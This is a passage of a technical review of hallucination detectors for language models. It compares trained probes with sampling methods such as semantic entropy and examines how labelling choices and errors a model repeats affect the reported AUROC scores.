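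ζ = (1/k) × [σ₁(f · v₁)² + ... + σₖ(f · vₖ)²]

Answers with a score above a cut-off receive the label "hallucinated" and the rest "truthful". A small neural network then learns from these labels.

The formula for ζ contains no measure of truth. If hidden states varied most with an answer's length or topic, ζ would pick out unusually long answers or unusual topics. The method avoids this partly by using some labels. Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off with a separate validation set of 100 labelled question-answer pairs. Such a small set is easy to produce, but it means that only the classifier's training data was unlabelled.

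For Llama 2 7B, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on labels for the same answers. The test set had about 200 questions, so the difference of 0.024 could easily be chance. On all four datasets, HaloScope's trained classifier did better than using ζ directly. As with IRIS, the detector did better than the source of the imperfect labels it was trained on.

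These comparisons depend on the test labels. Du and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if its similarity to the reference was above 0.5 according to BLEURT, a language model trained to score how well two texts match. They report similar results with ROUGE, but it also compares answers with a stored reference, so the two measures could share errors. If the validation labels also came from BLEURT, the layer and cut-off would have been chosen for how well they predicted BLEURT's scores. HaloScope closely matches the supervised classifier, so it can recover much of the same signal, but part of that signal may be the way an answer is written.

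### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. This target needs no reference answer, so training data could in principle come from any set of suitable questions.

To label a question, they sample ten answers from the model and use an entailment model to group them. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

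H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Ten answers that all name Canberra have an entropy of 0. If four name Canberra, four Sydney and two Melbourne, the entropy is 1.05, and ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30.

Kossen and colleagues then split these entropies into two classes, high and low, at the cut-off that minimizes the sum of squared distances from each class's average. For example, if five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.05 and 1.33, the best cut-off is between 0.33 and 1.05, which gives a sum of 0.11. A cut-off just below 0.33 gives 0.53, and one just above 1.05 gives 0.74. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked nearly as well, and soft labels did not improve results in early trials.

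The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden states of one further answer, which the model generates by always picking the most probable next token. Training requires the ten samples, but afterwards the probe needs only one answer, or none if it uses the hidden states at the last token of the question, which worked almost as well.

#### Familiar datasets

For comparison, Kossen and colleagues trained ordinary probes on correctness labels, using the same amount of data. They labeled short answers using the SQuAD F1 score, which measures word overlap. For full-sentence answers, GPT-4 or GPT-4o judged whether the answer meant the same as the expected one. They tested both kinds of probe against correctness labels produced in the same ways, so entropy probes avoid these labels only in training.

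The tests covered TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and the biomedical set BioASQ, with five language models. One model gave both short and long answers, making six comparisons. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.028 in favour of the entropy probes to 0.020 in favour of the correctness-trained probes.

The near tie is a good result for the entropy probes, because only the probes they were compared with could learn the biases in the test labels, such as a bias against long answers. It suggests either that this advantage was small or that the entropy probes were better at detecting actual errors. Testing against human labels could show which explanation is right.

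#### Unfamiliar datasets

The entropy probes did better in all six comparisons on unfamiliar datasets, by 0.022 to 0.105. For the main averages, Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. (One figure caption instead describes training on all datasets except the test dataset.) Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still beat both kinds of probe.

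They offer two explanations. One is that correctness-trained probes learn features specific to a dataset, such as a topic on which the model often fails. The other is that uncertainty should be easier to find in the hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on outside facts and noisy labels. To support this, they note that entropy probes predict high or low entropy with a higher AUROC than correctness-trained probes predict correctness.

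Some of the gap in that comparison may come from errors in the test labels, which lower a probe's measured AUROC even if the probe is excellent. The poor transfer could also arise partly because the labelling method scores answers differently across datasets. For example, the word-overlap score of a long answer depends on the length of the dataset's reference answers, and a probe that learned this relation on one dataset could be misled on another. Kossen and colleagues did not test this, but the entropy probes also did better on full-sentence answers labelled by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so word overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

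Entropy probes can use shortcuts too. BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers. For Llama 2 7B, probes on BioASQ predicted entropy very well even from early layers, which Kossen and colleagues attribute to recognising the type of question.

To check for such shortcuts, they added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The average entropy of Llama 2 7B's answers fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell, although it was trained without passages. This is consistent with the probe tracking uncertainty. Testing irrelevant passages of the same length would show whether adding any passage lowers the predictions.

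#### Copying the label source on purpose

*SEReDeEP* (2025) proposes adding semantic entropy probes to ReDeEP for answers based on retrieved documents. It cites earlier work in which such probes lost only about 10% in precision compared with full semantic entropy.

An entropy probe is expected to perform worse than semantic entropy because it is trained to imitate it. The probe also inherits semantic entropy's inability to detect consistent errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0 and the question is labeled "low" in the training data. This label correctly describes the agreement among the samples but is misleading about whether the answer is true. Collecting more such labels would only reinforce the probe's tendency to treat consistent errors as safe.

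## Labelling long answers by claim, entity or token

A single label per answer works for a short answer like "Hartford", but not for a page of text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, write about 77,000 long answers. A second model picked out about 65 checkable details per answer, such as names, dates and figures. If 5% of these details were wrong, at random, about 96% of the answers would contain at least one error. Nearly every answer would then be labelled "hallucinated", with no indication of which details to distrust.

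Labelling each sentence helps only partly. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), a sampling-based method that checks individual facts, points out that a sentence's truth can depend on the sentences before it. A sentence can also combine true and false details.

### One biography, four hallucination rates

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and moved to Paris in 1893. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, before she met Pierre Curie." This answer contains two errors, since she moved to Paris in 1891 and met Pierre in 1894.

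A claim is a short statement that can be true or false by itself, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". An entity is a name, date, number or similar item. The text has seven entities, not counting Marie Curie's name, which would already be in the question. The last row of the table uses words instead of tokens.

| Unit | Number | False | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
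| Claim | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Entity | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Word | 28 | 1 | 4% |

Labelling by claim catches both errors. Labelling by entity catches only "1893", because she did meet Pierre Curie and the mistake is in the word "before". If the annotator marked "before she met Pierre Curie" as one entity, the entity rate would rise to 29% and the word rate to 21%. The claim rate also depends on how the annotator divides the text. If "moved to Paris in 1893" were treated as one claim instead of two, there would be five claims and the rate would be 40%.

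Claims are harder to use for training a probe that reads one token at a time. Fact-checking systems such as FActScore and SAFE rewrite an answer as separate claims, and Obeso and colleagues object that a rewritten claim no longer corresponds to particular tokens. A claim may also be incomplete until the sentence ends, which is too late for a probe meant to flag hallucinations as the model writes.

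*Simple Factuality Probes*, published in the Findings of EMNLP in 2025, labels long answers by claim. It compares probes with methods that draw many samples, on models of up to 405 billion parameters, and reports similar accuracy with up to 100 times less compute. The choice of labels affects the accuracy comparison but not the reduction in compute.

### Entity labels from web search

Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers. They added LongFact++, which is about ten times larger and covers specialised topics, famous people, court cases and research with citations. Every question ends by asking for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, so the answers probably contain more errors than ordinary answers do.

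Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, then labels each answer. It copies out the entities word for word, searches for evidence and marks each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". An entity must be right in its context, so "1893" fails in the biography. Obeso and colleagues also prompt Claude to ignore small technicalities and look for things the answering model has made up. They count both "not supported" and "insufficient information" as hallucinated. They discard any entity they cannot match to the answer, because Claude occasionally comments on text that is not there.

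Every token in an entity takes the entity's label, and all other tokens count as not hallucinated. The probe is a logistic regression on each token's hidden state at a layer 95% of the way through the network, so it scores each token as the model writes it.

An entity's label can be too broad. If the year in "born in 2002" is wrong, the error may lie only in the last digits. The training loss therefore has two parts:

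(1 − ω) Σ wᵢ L(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ L(yₛ, highest pᵢ in entity s)

*L* is the ordinary loss for logistic regression. The first sum covers all tokens, with a weight *w* of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. If a false entity has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, they add 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11 to the first sum before weighting, but the entity adds only 0.11 to the second. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each entity. In testing, the probe also gives each entity the score of its highest-scoring token.

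The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench contains medical questions that Obeso and colleagues did not use for training.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The LoRA probe adds small trainable adjustments to the language model's layers, so the model is no longer frozen. The paper's abstract compares this version's score of 0.90 with 0.71 for semantic entropy. For a standard probe, which leaves the model frozen, the comparison is 0.87 with 0.71.

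To adapt semantic entropy to long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity, had the model continue it ten times, and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. However, continuations can differ without contradicting each other. After "She won", one might name a prize and another a scholarship, both correctly. Entropy would then be high for a true detail, so the 0.71 may reflect this adaptation as much as the limits of sampling.

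### How good the labels are

A person agreed with 84% of Claude's labels, but the check covered only 50 entities, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 71% and 92%. The check also couldn't reveal errors that Claude had missed.

In a second check, Obeso and colleagues had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and insert subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates. Across 100 texts, the labelling procedure found 729 of the 904 planted errors, or 81%. Claude correctly labelled every planted error it extracted as an entity, but it never extracted the other 175. The procedure also flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unaltered text.

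In training, the tokens of these missing entities count as not hallucinated, though with only a tenth of the weight of entity tokens. Testing leaves them out, because it scores only extracted entities. If real answers had the same share of unextracted errors, a probe that caught 65% of the labelled errors and none of the unextracted ones would catch only about 52% of all errors.

The false alarms limit the AUROC more directly. Suppose that 30% of the extracted entities are false, and that Claude flags all of these and 15.8% of the rest. Then *p* is 1.0 and *q* is 0.73 in the earlier notation, and a perfect detector would score 0.87 if the label errors were independent of its scores. The linear probe scores 0.87 and the LoRA probe exceeds this limit at 0.90, so either more than 30% of the entities are false, or Claude raises fewer false alarms on real answers, or the probes share some of Claude's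 mistakes. Shared mistakes are plausible because an obscure but true detail is hard to confirm by web search and may also leave the language model uncertain.

Obeso and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 of the test answers. With its labels, the AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.933 to 0.941 for one on Llama-3.3-70B. They take this as a sign that the labels don't depend much on the annotator, but two models from one company may well make the same mistakes.

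Planted errors may also differ from those that models make. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) trained probes on span labels for texts in which people had inserted errors and for texts written by a model. Probes trained on inserted errors were poor at detecting natural ones. An annotator that reads only text might not have the same difficulty, but Obeso and colleagues suspect that errors in reworded Wikipedia passages are easier to check than natural ones.

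Any faults in the labels can spread when others reuse them. Obeso and colleagues published their data, and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains linear probes and small neural networks on LongFact-annotations, which appears to be the same dataset. If so, good results in that paper would not independently confirm that Claude's labels are right.

### Errors that entity labels leave out

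Many false statements connect real entities in the wrong way, as "before she met Pierre Curie" does. Claude sometimes marks the whole clause in such cases, for example that a treaty was "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Half of the marked entities have at most five tokens, but a tenth have about 13 or more. The labels therefore cover some of these errors, without a clear rule about which. They are also not designed to capture faulty reasoning or contradictions of a supplied document, which the span labels in RAGTruth do cover.

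Span length may offer a shortcut to predicting the label, because long spans often arise when Claude has found an error that it can't pin to one name or date. Taking the highest token score also favours long spans. If each token had an independent 5% chance of a high score, a five-token span would have at least one high score 23% of the time and a 13-token span 49% of the time. Real token scores are not independent, but longer spans would still be more likely to have a high score. Scoring spans by length alone would test how much length matters.

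### Choices that change the score

Researchers have to decide what to do with details that nobody can confirm or refute. In the data from Prasad and colleagues, 65.5% of about five million entities were supported, 22.9% were not, and 11.6% had insufficient information. Their hallucination rate depends on how one treats the last group:

| Entities with insufficient information | Hallucination rate |
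|---|---|
| Counted as hallucinated | 34.5% |
| Dropped | 25.9% |
| Counted as not hallucinated | 22.9% |

Obeso and colleagues use the first rule, while Prasad and colleagues count only "not supported" entities as hallucinations in their evaluation. The rule can change the AUROC too. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.94 for separating unsupported entities from supported ones, but only 0.70 for separating unverifiable entities from supported ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.94 if the unverifiable entities are dropped and 0.86 if they count as hallucinated. The two teams report 0.94 and 0.87 for their probes, but these figures aren't comparable because the rule, the language model and the probe design all differ.

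Counting repeated mentions also changes the hallucination rate. An answer with ten entities, two of them false, has a rate of 20%. If it repeats one of the false ones four more times, and each mention counts, the rate is 43%. Counting every mention could also put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Once the text before an entity contains the error, all ten continuations may repeat it, and their agreement gives the error a low entropy score. A probe could have a similar problem if the hidden state at a later mention mainly reflects copying.

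Calculating AUROC over entities pooled from different answers can hide a probe's inability to locate errors within an answer. For example, an answer about an obscure person might contain 16 false entities out of 20, and an answer about a famous person 4 out of 20. A probe that gives every entity in the first answer the same high score and every entity in the second the same low score has an AUROC of 0.80 over all 40 entities. Its AUROC within each answer is 0.5, so it can't show a reader which details are wrong. Calculating AUROC within each answer and then averaging would expose this.

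Obeso and colleagues tested whether the probes rely on a related shortcut, recognising the type of entity. They measured AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's answers separately for dates, people, organisations and other types, and the results were broadly similar. The probes therefore do more than recognise that some types, such as citations, are often invented, but they could still benefit from recognising that a subject is obscure.

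Averaging over tokens would give a false citation of 20 tokens ten times the weight of a false date of two, and the many tokens outside entities would make almost any detector look accurate. Averaging over answers gives each answer equal weight, however many entities it has. If one answer has 30 false entities out of 60 and another has 1 out of 10, the share of false entities is 44% averaged over entities and 30% averaged over answers.

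Tests also usually rely on an annotator's marks for where each entity begins and ends, which aren't available in ordinary use. Prasad and colleagues trained a separate probe to find the entities. They used it on new answers from a model they had trained, inserting corrections as the model wrote. Of the entities their system flagged, 85% were hallucinated, but the system caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

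### Acting on a probe's score

A system can use a probe to stop a model from answering. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by replacing an answer with an abstention as soon as any token scored above 0.5. With Llama-3.3-70B, the share of questions answered fell from 76% to 19%, and the share of answers that were right rose from 28% to 50%. As a proportion of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% and right ones from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of about half the correct answers too large for practical use.

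Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes as rewards in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They estimate that checking every output with a language model and web search would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 using probes.

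Their labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked each entity twice with web search. When the two verdicts differed, the entity was labelled as having insufficient information. The labels still contain any mistakes that Gemini made both times.

One probe finds the entities in Gemma's answer and another estimates whether each is hallucinated. When the estimate reaches 0.7, Gemma must keep, retract or correct the statement. Two further probes, trained on Gemini's grades of earlier attempts, score the retraction or correction, and Gemma's original version checks that the text is readable and specific. The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model in training can't increase its reward by changing its own hidden states. It could still find wording that the probes score wrongly.

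The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model's ordinary answers. The other 48 came from inserting corrections and retractions into the text, which resolved existing errors (13 points) and led Gemma to hallucinate less in what it wrote next (35 points). The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and insertions but without the training, reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

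Label errors could affect both the training and these results. Prasad and colleagues evaluated the system with the same prompts and tools that produced the training labels, and they acknowledge that most labels are therefore "internally consistent by construction". If Gemini regularly rejected a certain kind of true statement, training could teach Gemma to withdraw such statements, and the evaluation would count this as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues also audited labels by hand.

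The reward rules do little to prevent this. They describe rewards for corrections and retractions, but none for keeping a true statement. The two reward probes were also trained only on entities that Gemini had labelled "not supported", so none of their training examples were labelled as the withdrawal of a true statement. Before training, Gemma kept 39.5% of the entities that Gemini had rejected. Gemini may have been wrong about some of these, but the grading scheme counts each one Gemma kept as a mistake by Gemma.

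Without insertions, the trained model's answers contained an average of 63.4 checkable details, compared with 63.6 for the original model, and its scores on standard tests changed little. With insertions, the average fell to 59.1. These counts make it unlikely that the trained model avoids specific statements in general, but they can't show whether it now avoids particular facts that Gemini tends to reject.

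## Probes compared with sampling and self-consistency

Studies differ on whether probes or sampling-based detectors work better. One reason is that models give the same wrong answer to some questions every time they are sampled, and test sets vary in how many of these errors they contain.

### Semantic entropy for ten answers

The best-known version of semantic entropy comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which appeared in the journal *Nature*. Suppose a model answers the question "Who painted *The Night Watch*?" ten times:

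| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rembrandt | 3 | Rembrandt |
| It was painted by Rembrandt | 2 | Rembrandt |
| Rembrandt van Rijn painted it | 1 | Rembrandt |
| Vermeer | 2 | Vermeer |
| Johannes Vermeer painted it | 1 | Vermeer |
| Frans Hals | 1 | Hals |

As in the training of semantic entropy probes, answers that imply each other form one group. The comparison takes the question into account, so "Rembrandt" counts as implying "It was painted by Rembrandt". The groups contain six, three and one answers, and with natural logarithms the semantic entropy is

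−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Treating the six wordings as six different answers would give an entropy of 1.70. The difference is greatest when a model names Rembrandt every time but words each answer differently, which gives an entropy of 2.30 over wordings and a semantic entropy of 0.

This "discrete" version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses the probability that the model gave each answer, adjusted for length so that long answers don't count for less. If this adjusted probability were 0.8 for each Rembrandt answer, 0.5 for each Vermeer answer and 0.2 for the Hals answer, the groups would total 4.8, 1.5 and 0.2, or 74%, 23% and 3%, and the entropy would fall to 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

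Grouping answers by meaning can produce high entropy even when every answer is correct. Llama 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but not the reverse, so the answers fell into different groups and the entropy was high.

### SelfCheckGPT, EigenScore and P(True)

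SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with each other or with the answer under test. According to *BEACON* (2026), the comparison can use shared words, vector similarity or the estimated probability that one text contradicts another. In the example, four of the ten samples contradict the answer "Rembrandt", giving it a score of 0.4, while seven contradict "Vermeer", giving it a score of 0.7. Semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases because it measures uncertainty about the question, regardless of which answer the user received.

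Semantic entropy can be adapted to a particular claim, but the result can be misleading. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 samples by whether they support, contradict or are neutral towards a claim, and calculates the entropy over these three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 samples support the claim or all 25 contradict it.

Like a probe, EigenScore uses hidden states rather than the text of the sampled answers, but it is not trained on labels. Aiersilan takes the final layer's hidden state for the last token of each of ten samples. The score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of these vectors' covariance matrix. The eigenvalues measure how far the vectors spread in different directions, so similar answers give similar vectors, small eigenvalues and a low score.

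P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced along with P(IK), is the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt includes the model's sampled answers and up to 20 examples with correct verdicts, so this version uses some labels, but not to train weights.

### The 2024 comparison with a supervised probe

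Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google queries and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in one sentence without seeing a source passage. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a supervised probe.

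Later research suggests that this probe was weak. It was a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state, trained on only 400 questions per dataset, and the RAGTruth results suggest that both choices hurt performance. The comparison was fair for a simple probe in 2024, but it does not show how well a probe can perform.

Farquhar and colleagues labelled answers with GPT-4, which they found agreed with human judgements better than the other automatic methods they tried. For answers of a few words, they used word overlap instead, with a cut-off of 0.5 on the SQuAD F1 score. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy was among the detectors whose scores changed least with the label source.

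They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and labelled 150 claims from them by hand, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The average semantic entropy over the six questions detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. This test used human labels but no probe, because GPT-4's hidden states were not available.

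### Confabulations and other errors

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only the hallucinations they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a common misconception.

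The labels in their tests don't make this distinction. GPT-4 marked a wrong answer as an error whether or not the model would have repeated it, so semantic entropy was penalized for missing errors it was not meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe their AUROCs as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. For example, if 20% of the errors were consistent and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on those, an overall AUROC of 0.79 would mean 0.87 on the confabulations.

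They also argue that confabulations must be a large share of all errors, because the probe could in principle detect other kinds too and still did worse. This inference depends on how good the probe was, since a poorly trained one would have done worse even if many of the errors were consistent.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They took each model's most probable answer to questions from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ, and had a language model label it by comparing it with the reference. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

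This is a strict definition. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that all 15 samples give it is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, so more than half of such errors would count as inconsistent. With fewer samples or a lower temperature (less randomness in word choice), more errors would count as self-consistent.

The researchers then built two test sets for each model and dataset, with equal numbers of errors. Both sets included correct answers, but one contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. The table shows AUROCs averaged over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

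| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy scores low largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. If every such error has an entropy of 0, a correct answer can only tie with the errors, which counts as half in the AUROC, or have a higher entropy, which counts as zero. If 80% of the correct answers have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is therefore 0.40. Two of the eight measured values are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the detector drew its own samples.

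Any other score computed only from the model's output distribution has the same problem, because the samples agree as closely on a repeated error as on a known answer.

The probes' results are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that probes will do worse on such errors. The probes scored 0.10 to 0.14 lower on them on average, but still well above chance. Each probe was a small neural network that read the last token's hidden state and was trained only on the kind of error it was tested on. A probe trained on a normal mixture of errors might do worse on the self-consistent ones, especially if they were rare in its training data.

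### Label errors among the self-consistent errors

A model that can answer a question correctly will usually repeat that answer across samples. If the answer is mislabeled as wrong, it looks like a self-consistent error. Even a low rate of label errors can therefore substantially affect the group of answers labeled as self-consistent errors.

In a constructed example, a model answers 1,000 questions, and the label source wrongly marks 4% of the correct answers as hallucinated:

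| Answers | Truly correct | Truly wrong | Correct but labelled wrong | Perfect detector gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same every time | 500 | 40 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Varying | 100 | 360 | 4 | 0.99 |

A third of the answers labeled as self-consistent errors are actually correct, compared with about 1% of those labeled as inconsistent errors. Even a perfect detector would therefore score only 0.83 on the self-consistent group, close to the 0.81 that Tan and colleagues measured for probes. Some of the difficulty they attribute to the hidden states could come from the wrong labels.

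Label errors might also help explain their finding on model size. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The number of correct answers mislabelled as errors would also hold steady or rise, since larger models give more correct answers that could be mislabelled.

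Faulty reference answers probably account for at most about a tenth of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, provided that Llama-3.1-70B also knows the true answers. In their results, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. If the references were wrong, both models would often give the same true answer and both would be marked wrong. The one-tenth limit doesn't cover cases where the judge misread one model's wording.

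### A second model's hidden states

Because different models tend to repeat different errors, Tan and colleagues added a second model as a verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe learns from its hidden states. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe)

They chose λ on validation data. For probes trained and tested on the same dataset, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and from 0.91 to 0.94 on inconsistent ones.

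They also compared four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ. Its own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

Even a verifier with fewer than half as many parameters did almost as well as the probe on the model that had made the errors. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight for the original model's hidden states was zero. A verifier's probe, like the observer probes on RAGTruth, can use only the text and the verifier's own knowledge. The probe on the answering model may be doing much the same. If so, its 0.825 is not evidence of a hidden signal that the model "knew" it was wrong. The large verifiers may also just know more science, so it would be useful to know how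 well a verifier does when asked directly whether the answer is true.

### How the mix of errors decides the ranking

AUROC is an average over errors, so the AUROC on a mixed test set is a weighted average of the values for the two kinds of error, as long as the detector and the correct answers stay the same. If a share *s* of the errors is self-consistent,

AUROC = s × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors)

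For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues measured 0.52 and 0.92 for semantic entropy, and 0.74 and 0.90 for probes trained on SciQ. Mixing the errors in different proportions would give the following figures:

| Self-consistent share of errors | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Semantic entropy outperforms the probe when all errors are inconsistent, matches it when 10% are consistent, and trails it by 0.10 when 50% are consistent. These figures are approximate because the probe values come from two separately trained probes. A probe trained on TriviaQA itself, which scored 0.79 and 0.93, would outperform semantic entropy whatever the share of consistent errors.

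The share of errors that are self-consistent depends on the dataset and the model. A set of popular misconceptions such as TruthfulQA probably produces many self-consistent errors, while a set that keeps only questions the model sometimes gets right produces none. If a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors and a larger one makes 100 and 50, the share rises from 14% to 33%. This shifts the comparison in favour of probes, even though neither detector has changed.

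### Error types in 30 samples

Orgad and colleagues sorted answers less strictly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a higher temperature and counted how often the model gave the right answer, the most common wrong answer and other answers. They then trained probes to recognise each type from the hidden states of a single answer, generated by always taking the most probable next token. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four models.

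| Type | Definition | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | in at least half the samples | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | one right, one wrong, about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | more than ten different ones | 0.84–0.90 |

Probes can predict fairly well from hidden states whether a model would give many different answers, which is what sampling measures, but they predict much less well whether it would repeat the same wrong answer. A probe's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark may therefore come largely from detecting the same uncertainty that semantic entropy measures.

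The 0.59 to 0.67 for consistently incorrect answers is compatible with the 0.81 in *Too Consistent to Detect*. Orgad and colleagues' probe had to separate repeated errors from everything else, including other kinds of wrong answer, while the probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* only had to separate them from correct answers. The two papers also define repeated errors differently. Orgad and colleagues' "consistently incorrect" category includes cases where a model gives one wrong answer 15 times out of 30 and the right one 10 times, and those samples vary enough for semantic entropy to detect the error.

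In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose the best of the 30 answers. This improved accuracy on all three tasks, with gains of 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. Semantic entropy can't make this choice because it gives all 30 answers the same score. Choosing with a probe only helps if at least one answer is right. If the model makes the same error every time, the probe could flag the error but not correct it.

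### Reading the answer token

The probes compared with semantic entropy may have used hidden states from the wrong position. Orgad and colleagues compared several positions, choosing the best layer for each. Their table covers trivia, a set of mathematics problems, and Winobias, where the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to.

| Dataset and model | End of question | Last token of answer | Exact answer token |
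|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Winobias, Mistral-7B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Probes on the exact answer token outperformed probes on the last token by 0.02 to 0.18. The signal is fairly strong at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It weakens as the response begins, peaks at the exact answer and rises again towards the end.

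Orgad and colleagues did not test semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT, so their table does not show that a better-placed probe beats sampling. The best training-free method they tested on TriviaQA used the lowest score the model gave any token of the exact answer, and it reached 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. P(True) reached 0.74 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama.

### Cost in forward passes

A forward pass is one run through all of a model's layers. Generating a 20-token answer takes about 20 passes, one per token, while reading a finished answer takes one, because the model can process all the answer's tokens together. The table shows the additional work for a 20-token answer, assuming ten samples of the same length.

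| Detector | Extra passes of the answering model | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, hidden states saved while writing | 0 | small classifier |
| Probe, answer read again | 1 | small classifier |
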